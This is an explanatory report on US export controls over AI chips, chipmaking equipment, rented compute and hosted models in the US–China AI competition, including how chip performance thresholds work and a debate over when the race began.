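# Control of Cloud Computing and AI Model Access in the US–China AI Competition, Compared with Chip Export Controls

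## What controls on chips, rented computing and hosted models act on

The United States and China compete to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States tries to slow China by withholding what AI depends on. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. These are ordinary export controls, which require a seller to get permission before sending an object across a border. A government can also withhold access to chips that stay in someone else's data center, or to a finished AI model that stays on its developer's servers. The United States did both in 2026, with a June order that cut foreign nationals off from two models of the US developer Anthropic and a November rule on renting advanced chips.

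How much hold each of these gives depends on what the customer walks away with.

### From the factory to the user

An AI system begins with chipmaking equipment. Companies such as ASML of the Netherlands sell the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon. A factory, most often one of TSMC's in Taiwan, uses them to make processors designed by another company, most often Nvidia. Data-center operators buy the processors by the thousand, put them in servers and supply power and cooling. They use the computing power ("compute" for short) themselves or rent it out. An AI developer then trains a model on chips it owns or rents. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or keep them on servers it controls and let customers send in requests (a hosted model).

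| Link | Who owns it | What the customer receives | What the supplier still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The toolmaker, then the chip factory | The machine | Spare parts, servicing, know-how |
| Advanced AI chips | The chip company, then the buyer | The chip | Software updates and support |
| Data center | The operator | Floor space, power and cooling for the customer's own servers, or the use of the operator's | The building and the power supply |
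| Rented compute | The operator or cloud company | Time on the chips, over a network | The chips, and the power to end the rental |
| Training | The developer that runs it | A file of weights, which it can copy elsewhere | The chips, if the developer rented them |
| Open model weights | The developer, then everyone with a copy | The whole model | Nothing that it can take back |
| Hosted model | The developer | Answers | The weights, the account and the off switch |

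Chips are harder for a supplier to control after delivery than rented computing or hosted models. Once a server is installed abroad, Nvidia has no practical way to recover it. US law can still restrict its use. Chips already installed abroad can need new US authorization if their owner starts using them for restricted rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the owner is responsible for complying, and enforcement depends on someone detecting a breach.

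Suppliers have more control over equipment because complex machines need parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made this point in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter had asked for exceptions for goods that reached China lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused, saying that those goods need parts and components to keep working.

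### Training, running, and why both work from another continent

Training starts with weights that are close to random. The developer's software feeds the model a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After trillions of words, the predictions become good. Running a trained model, called inference, leaves the weights fixed. The software does the same kind of arithmetic on a user's request once for each piece of the answer. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. One answer takes a tiny fraction of that computing, but a service with millions of users can need as many chips as training did.

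The chips in a training run must sit close together because they constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA lists a rate of 900 gigabytes per second for the link between its H100 chips, far faster than any ordinary internet connection. The people in charge of the run can be anywhere, since they only need to send their data and code, start the job, monitor the error and download the weights at the end. Running a model remotely takes even less traffic, a few kilobytes of text each way, and crossing an ocean adds a fraction of a second.

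Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, judges rented computing more than sufficient for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work, but notes that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still need on-site chips. Data law can also discourage companies from renting computing abroad. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in 2023 that Chinese rules on moving data across borders encouraged companies to store data and train models in China.

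Renting chips gives a company more control than using a hosted model, though both happen over a network. A company that rents chips chooses the software, brings its own data, trains whatever it likes and keeps the resulting weights after the contract ends. A company that uses a hosted model connects through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands its programs use to send requests to the developer's servers. It pays by the amount of text processed and never sees the weights. If the developer closes the account, the company keeps the answers it has already received but can no longer use the model.

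### Export licences

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is its permission for a seller to send particular goods to a particular buyer, and most exports don't need one. *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*, BIS's 2010 primer for newcomers, lists four things for exporters to consider: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. In the primer's running example, an exporter needs a licence to ship a polygraph to Honduras but can ship one to Iceland without a licence unless the buyer or the purpose is of concern.

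BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but that matters little because US jurisdiction extends to some foreign-made goods. It covers those with more than a set share of US content (generally 25%) and certain goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

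To restrict chips by destination, the rules rely on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but Macau does not, so the rules repeatedly refer to "D:5 or Macau".

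Controls can depend on who will receive the item. The Entity List names companies, institutes and people whose involvement in a deal can trigger a licence requirement, in addition to any that apply to the item and the country. The listed party may be the buyer, an intermediary or the final user.

An end-use control requires a licence for certain uses of an item. A part that needs no licence for a Chinese office network may need one if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer. Such controls depend heavily on what the seller knows or should have found out.

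All of this assumes that an item moves. BIS interprets "item" broadly, and the primer counts downloading software from a website or giving a technical explanation over the telephone as an export. But a customer who uses a distant chip remotely doesn't receive the chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's longstanding advice that a company providing computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service fell outside the EAR. In BIS's view, if anyone was exporting, it was the customer. The 2022 controls therefore blocked shipping a server to Shanghai but not using one remotely from there.

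Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. For some goods, BIS weighs each application on its facts ("case-by-case review"). For others, it applies a "presumption of denial", which means it starts from the position that the application should be refused.

### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on its total processing performance, or TPP. Nearly all the arithmetic in training and running a model consists of one step, the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP measures how fast a chip can do that, by a formula in the Federal Register (2025):

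TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because chip companies conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip can typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference, so a company cannot lower its chip's score by advertising only one format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

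Take the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 and 2023, in its main server version. NVIDIA's specifications give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The figure carries an asterisk, and the footnote in NVIDIA (2024) explains that it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and that the speed halves without it. The US definition uses the speed without the shortcut. So:

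- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
- 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second
- 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result. The figure is 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Anyone who missed the asterisk and used the sparsity figure would get double that.

The H100's score is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. Some slower chips also need a licence if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. National Law Review puts Nvidia's newer B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at 54,000. BIS adds the scores of a group of chips to get their "aggregate TPP", which is 126,656 for a standard server with eight H100s.

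TPP is based on a chip's advertised theoretical peak performance and does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it noticeably better at running large models. When BIS relaxed its policy on chips of that class in January 2026, it limited memory speed as well as TPP.

### One company, four routes

Suppose a software company in Shanghai, on no US list, wants an AI system that can write and check code for its clients.

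A company in Shanghai could buy chips, but the seller would need a licence for an H100 because China is a D:5 country and the chip is above the control threshold. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 from the United States to China, including the H200, get case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The B200 is above that limit, so applications to export it face a presumption of denial. Buying through a Singapore subsidiary would make matters worse, because the same presumption applies to companies abroad with a Chinese parent, even for the H200. If the company turns to Chinese-made chips, the controls on chipmaking equipment affect it by limiting the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make.

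A Chinese company could rent advanced chips instead of buying them, as the Shanghai start-up INF Tech did. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200, through a data center in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. Tan estimates that this is enough to fine-tune a leading model, meaning to adapt an existing one with some further training, but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal, even from data centers inside the United States. The remote-access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide Chinese companies with compute above a set amount, though on National Law Review's reading its text does not cover facilities on US soil.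 The burden falls on the chip seller and the data center, and the Chinese company does not itself apply for a licence.

The company could open an account with the developer of a hosted model. For writing and checking code, this may well be the best choice, because the company needs no chips of its own and no engineers who can train models. Customs officers cannot block access because nothing is shipped, but the developer may refuse customers from China under its own terms, or a government may order it to refuse them, as Washington ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. Either can happen after the company has built its product around the model.

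A Chinese company could also download an open-weight model, which requires no US licence. In January 2025 BIS created a control on model weights, 4E091, but it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the control in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The company still has to buy or rent chips to run the downloaded model, but far fewer. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights or more. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold a model of that size with some memory to spare. Serving a large number of users would take many copies of the model. By National Law Review's calculation, the remote-access rule begins to apply at 95 eight-chip H100 servers.

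## When the AI competition is argued to have begun

Writers date the start of the AI competition between the United States and China anywhere from the 1990s to January 2025. They mostly agree on what happened but disagree on what counts as a start. Some date it from a government's declaration that it wants to lead the world in AI. Others date it from the first time one country withheld technology from the other, or from the first Chinese models about as good as the American ones. The competition can also be said to begin when both sides believe they are in a race.

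The choice of start date affects how to interpret the export controls. If China was already racing when the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, the controls were a response, but if it wasn't, they may have helped to start a race.

### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

In early 2015 the fastest publicly known supercomputer was China's Tianhe-2, which ran on 3.1 million Intel processor cores, as The Register (2015) reported. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department had told Intel that it needed an export licence to supply more processors for Chinese supercomputer projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied, and the department turned it down. In February 2015 a committee of several US departments added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the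 national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*).

The stated reason was nuclear weapons, and BIS repeated it four years later when it listed the supercomputer maker Sugon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) explains, without citing AI, that the university had used US processors in supercomputers that BIS believed were supporting nuclear explosive activities.

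The refusal resembles the later chip controls in that Washington withheld processors to try to hold back Chinese research. But it applied to four named institutions rather than a whole country, and it followed a much older policy. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) describes how the United States has since the 1990s approved exports to China for civilian users and refused those that would directly strengthen China's military. Kot traces the destabilizing side of the technology rivalry to that decade, but also mentions a starting date of about 2014, when the Pentagon adopted its "Third Offset" strategy to widen the American technological lead over Russia and China.

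An investigation in The Wire China also opens in 2015, but with Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, pressing Obama administration officials about China's push into chips. Krzanich was then chairman of the US chip industry's trade group. According to Newsday, China's push had begun in 2014 with the "Big Fund", through which the Chinese government put huge sums into hundreds of semiconductor companies. So 2014 or 2015 is a reasonable start date for the rivalry over chips, but an early one for the rivalry over AI.

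### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

The best-known starting point is AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the best player in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, argues in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that these matches were China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the Soviet satellite gave Americans in 1957. He cites the more than 280 million Chinese viewers who watched the 2016 games, the national AI plan that the central government issued less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, and Chinese investors' 48% share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. The idea soon spread in the press. The Star's *China sets goal of rapidly surpassing US* (2018) presented AlphaGo as the trigger of a broader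 race between the two countries, and Newsweek (2019) used the line "the AI race was on" when retelling the story from Lee's side.

AlphaGo probably sped up a Chinese AI push that was already under way. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its plan on July 8, 2017, about six weeks after Ke Jie lost, which is very little time to prepare a document with targets running to 2030 and get many ministries to accept it. China also already had a three-year AI plan from May 2016, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It came two months after the Lee Sedol match but was meant to carry out a 2015 policy. Most of the venture money can't have been the response to the national plan that Lee suggests it was, since the plan only came out on July 20. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that Chinese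 technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

The plan is better evidence than the match. In it, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and spoke of building a "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion (about $145 billion) in 2030. The State Council said China led the world in speech and image recognition, but admitted that it lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

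From the first weeks, people disagreed about whether the plan amounted to entering a race. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) presented its translators' readings side by side. Rogier Creemers thought the plan was unlike the moon landing, which had one clear objective. He saw a long wish list, much of it about health care costs, traffic and the conduct of officials, with some items included to keep rival ministries happy. He also warned against seeing it as a ploy for world domination. Elsa Kania read it as a detailed and well-funded agenda by leaders who saw AI as a core part of international competition, and she pointed to its passages on sharing civilian advances with the military. The text supports both readings. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) gives a fair idea of how American journalists received the plan while its meaning was still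 being debated.

### A commission, a chatbot and a month between

The US case for treating AI as a contest with China took official form in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of lobbying published in May 2026, gives the commission's report a large role in what followed, partly because of the people involved. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies,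 makes a similar point about Schmidt, who founded a private organization with the same aims and much the same leadership when the commission closed. Both sources treat 2021 as the year when talk of a race was institutionalized, but neither dates the start of the race to that year.

Brandon Kirk Williams, then a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, dates the start to 2022. In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), he writes that "two earthquakes" opened a new era of competition: the chip controls of October 2022 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise calls the controls a decisive shift, because they targeted the computing behind the most advanced AI. Kot uses the word "escalated", which is consistent with an account that starts three decades earlier.

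Of Williams's two events, the controls came first, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the officials who wrote them were not reacting to it. Some analysts date the start of China's push for frontier models to when Chinese companies invested heavily in catching up with ChatGPT, by which time the controls were already in force. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that AI did not become a summit-level topic between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping until 2023.

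### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones. Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Williams writes that belief in American leadership collapsed and that the two countries have since "reached a new stage". Free Malaysia Today's timeline *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) includes an entry for the "DeepSeek shock".

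January 2025 may be too late or too early a date for parity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that Zhipu's GLM-4 had matched Western frontier performance in early 2024 and that DeepSeek's own V3 had done so in late 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called DeepSeek over-hyped in May 2025 and said it might become a closer competitor if it had far more computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for chip controls, so Clark is not a neutral judge, but DeepSeek had indeed produced a model of similar quality without similar resources, and January 2025 was mostly when Americans noticed.

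Commentators have continued to propose new turning points. In May 2025, a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as one, ranking the AI chip with the top American products. A year later, shortly before the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Zhang (2026) listed AI models alongside chips among the things the US and Chinese governments would bargain over.

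### The dates against the tests

| Date | A government declares that it wants to lead in AI | One country withholds computing from the other | Models are about equally good | Both sides believe in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: supercomputer refusal | No | Yes, from four institutions, over nuclear weapons | No | No |
| 2016–17: AlphaGo and the Chinese plan | Yes, China | No | No, though China claims a lead in speech and image recognition | Partly: Chinese technologists and the US press |
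| 2021: US commission report | A commission urges the US government to compete | Commission asks for it | No | In Washington, increasingly |
| October–November 2022: chip controls and ChatGPT | No new goal | Yes, from a whole country, with AI as a target | No; Chinese companies rush to catch up | More than before |
| January 2025: DeepSeek | Goals already set | Controls already in force | Close | Yes for leadership in AI, doubtful for human-level AI |

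The start of the AI competition can be dated to 2017 if the criterion is intentions, or to October 2022 if it is export controls. The 2015 refusal meets only the criterion of denial, and only if the purpose of the denial doesn't matter. The 2021 report is weak on every criterion except belief.

None of the dates meets the stricter definition of an arms race that Kot cites from the defense analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre's definition requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries, as before the First World War. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that was a small fraction of a defense budget above $800 billion. Scharre accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt AI across their industries. Kot still uses "arms race" as a metaphor for how states act when they fear falling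 behind.

### Did American companies invent the race?

Sceptics argue that companies and officials in the United States promoted the story of a race before China was racing for the same thing. Much of the evidence concerns companies that wanted to avoid regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared response to proposals to break up Facebook, saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute includes this in its timeline, along with a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by big technology companies.

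Transformer cites an earlier example from 2017, when, by the New Yorker's account, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman had used the claim as a sales pitch. Companies that sell to the military made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

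Politicians then repeated the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses raised the rivalry between nations and several senators then took it up. By May 2025, politicians from both parties were making the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying much the same at the same hearing.

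This shows that companies used the race story and profited from it, but it is much weaker evidence that they invented it. Zuckerberg's notes, the letter and the hearings all came after July 2017, when China released its AI plan, and Transformer itself dates American fears of losing the race to that plan. Governments also had their own reasons to use the story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that the cold-war framing comes largely from officials and policy experts who treat AI as a security matter because it has military uses.

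The better sceptical argument is that China is not racing toward AGI at all, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say in The Wire China. They say that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt AGI is close, that the leadership has not made it a national target, and that the government has shown no sign of a giant AGI project. The only AGI race they see is among American companies. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

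The Wire China article and Transformer's history are not independent sources, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article and the research paper that the history draws on. Transformer also makes a poor comparison between the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised and the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, because it leaves out Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the Chinese state.

Those who think the race is real cite Chinese leaders' statements and China's spending. In June 2024 Xi told scientists that they were "in the front line and main battlefield of international competition". Williams treats this as a program that Xi has organized the economy around, and points out that local governments supplied two-thirds of China's public money for science and technology in 2022, so the central government's budget omits most of it. Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment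 in AI. Those who think the race is real also cite the 2017 plan, which came from the Chinese government rather than American lobbyists.

The two sides of this argument are mostly describing different races. China declared in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and it has spent accordingly. That is a race in the ordinary sense, and American companies did not invent it. There is little evidence that China is also in a race to AGI, in which the first to build it would gain lasting dominance.

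### Whether the controls answered a race or helped to start one

US officials gave a military reason for the October 2022 chip export controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that they were aimed at China's military capacity and that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling". By that reasoning, it hardly matters when the AI competition began, because a chip can help design a missile whether or not the two countries are competing in AI.

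The date matters much more if the aim was to reach AGI first. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that this aim grew out of work on AI safety. Researchers had proposed limiting computing power to prevent anyone from obtaining dangerous AI, and around 2021 and 2022 policymakers applied the idea to China in particular. Triolo calls the resulting arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. The chronology only partly supports his account. Transformer reports that key officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, so the motive fits the later rounds of controls better than the first.

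Kot explains the competition as a security dilemma, which doesn't require either side to be the aggressor. One state's effort to make itself safer makes another less safe, and the other responds. AI makes this worse because outsiders find it hard to tell civilian from military uses. Kot argues that China's political system adds to the difficulty because the state has strong control over private companies and ties civilian industry to the military. As Washington lost confidence that it could tell civilian from military uses, it moved from refusing particular buyers to restricting the whole country. Triolo objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have few or no military links. Kot's argument could still hold if Triolo is right, because it depends on what Washington could verify.

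The 2015 refusal gives some idea of how China reacts to export controls. In Daily Sun's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China*, an expert predicted at the time that the refusal would give the Chinese more reason to develop their own technology. Within six months China had put export restrictions on its own supercomputing hardware, according to Sovereign Data (2015). In 2019 BIS still counted the defense university among the three institutions leading China's work on the next generation of supercomputers. The university had stayed in the field despite the refusal, though nobody can say how far it would have got with Intel's chips.

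China set up the Big Fund in 2014 and issued its national AI plan in 2017, so the US chip controls of 2022 did not create its wish for its own chips or for leadership in AI, though they may well have strengthened it. Phenomenal World (2025) judges the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which each side's measures provoke harsher ones from the other.

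The controls do not appear to have also pushed Beijing into a race for AGI, since its plans should show one by now. The five-year plan of March 2026, written after more than three years of chip controls, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warned that American efforts to get there first could change that.

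## How controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work

The October 2022 rule contained two controls. One restricts sales of the fastest AI chips to China, which limits how much compute Chinese companies can buy now. The other restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, which limits how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make in later years. The equipment control takes longer to have an effect, because a chip factory takes years to build and its machines then run for many more. But without it the chip control would matter less each year, since companies that can't buy from Nvidia will look for chips made in China.

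### A handful of suppliers

Both controls work only because very few companies make the key products, and a buyer they cut off has no comparable supplier. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips placed beside an AI processor to supply it with data. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

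Only Nvidia and Micron are American. The US government reaches the other four partly through diplomacy and partly through its foreign direct product (FDP) rules, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods made with US technology, software or tools. Each FDP rule covers a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so an FDP rule for AI chips bound for China covers those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

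These rules can cover goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. The German company Bosch paid a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 because two of its German subsidiaries had sold sensors and automotive software without the required US licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The sales needed licences because the major equipment in the subsidiaries' plants was the direct product of US technology, and the subsidiaries knew that the Chinese company Huawei, which is on the Entity List, or its affiliates would use the products. The US toolmaker Applied Materials paid about $252 million in February 2026. After the US government added one of its customers to the list, the company had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and wrongly treated the machines it finished there as foreign-made.

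### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule created control codes for AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools, and added two foreign direct product (FDP) rules. It also restricted what Americans could do to support advanced chip production in China, so a Chinese factory could lose its American service engineers as well as access to new machines.

Under the first threshold, a chip needed a licence only if it had a high processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia made versions of its chips with the same processing speed but a slower link, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and adopted the current test, which uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance per square millimeter.

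The 2023 revision also stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips without a licence through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS now required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, and presumed that it would refuse applications. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, but presumed approval for most buyers there.

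Companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly for them to understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) answered that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Chinese companies later did stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the time BIS restricted it in December 2024, they had accumulated more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

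The December 2024 rules also restricted more equipment and added FDP rules for foreign-made tools. Some of these FDP rules are aimed at particular Chinese factories on the Entity List. The December rules also put software keys under the same controls as the software they unlock, which matters for chip-design software. BIS said it was responding to China's efforts to build more factories and fund its own toolmakers.

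Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring export licences for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States eased this restriction that July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026 BIS went further and opened the way for the H200, a much stronger chip. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, case-by-case review requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and several conditions that BIS sets out at length:

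- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

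The 50% cap is a ratio, so the limit on China's compute rises as American companies buy more H200s. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through America first. It then incurs a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that such sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 2024 rules were instead based on the argument that advanced chips and memory would help China's military.

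On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad because exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, had moved the test to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce the rule. The guidance confirmed that the test had stayed in force throughout and applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Crowell & Moring add that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

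The November 2026 changes include a requirement that exporters get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, to prevent diversion to China. Shipments to US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. BIS also stopped letting chip factories and packaging companies certify for themselves that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer needed no licence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi as a result.

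### What became of the H200 licences

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, partly because Beijing had advised against the purchases. The first deliveries came in August, under import permits that China grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows up to 100,000 chips per company and that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

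By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia can't have booked most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

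BIS has been stricter about Chinese-owned sites abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it, according to ChinaTalk.

### How much compute China has

There is no public count of China's AI chips, so researchers add up estimates of domestic production, legal imports and smuggling. They usually express the total in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

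Epoch AI's figures imply that there were about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million in 2026, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from US-designed chips. The institute puts US compute for training AI at roughly 16 times China's.

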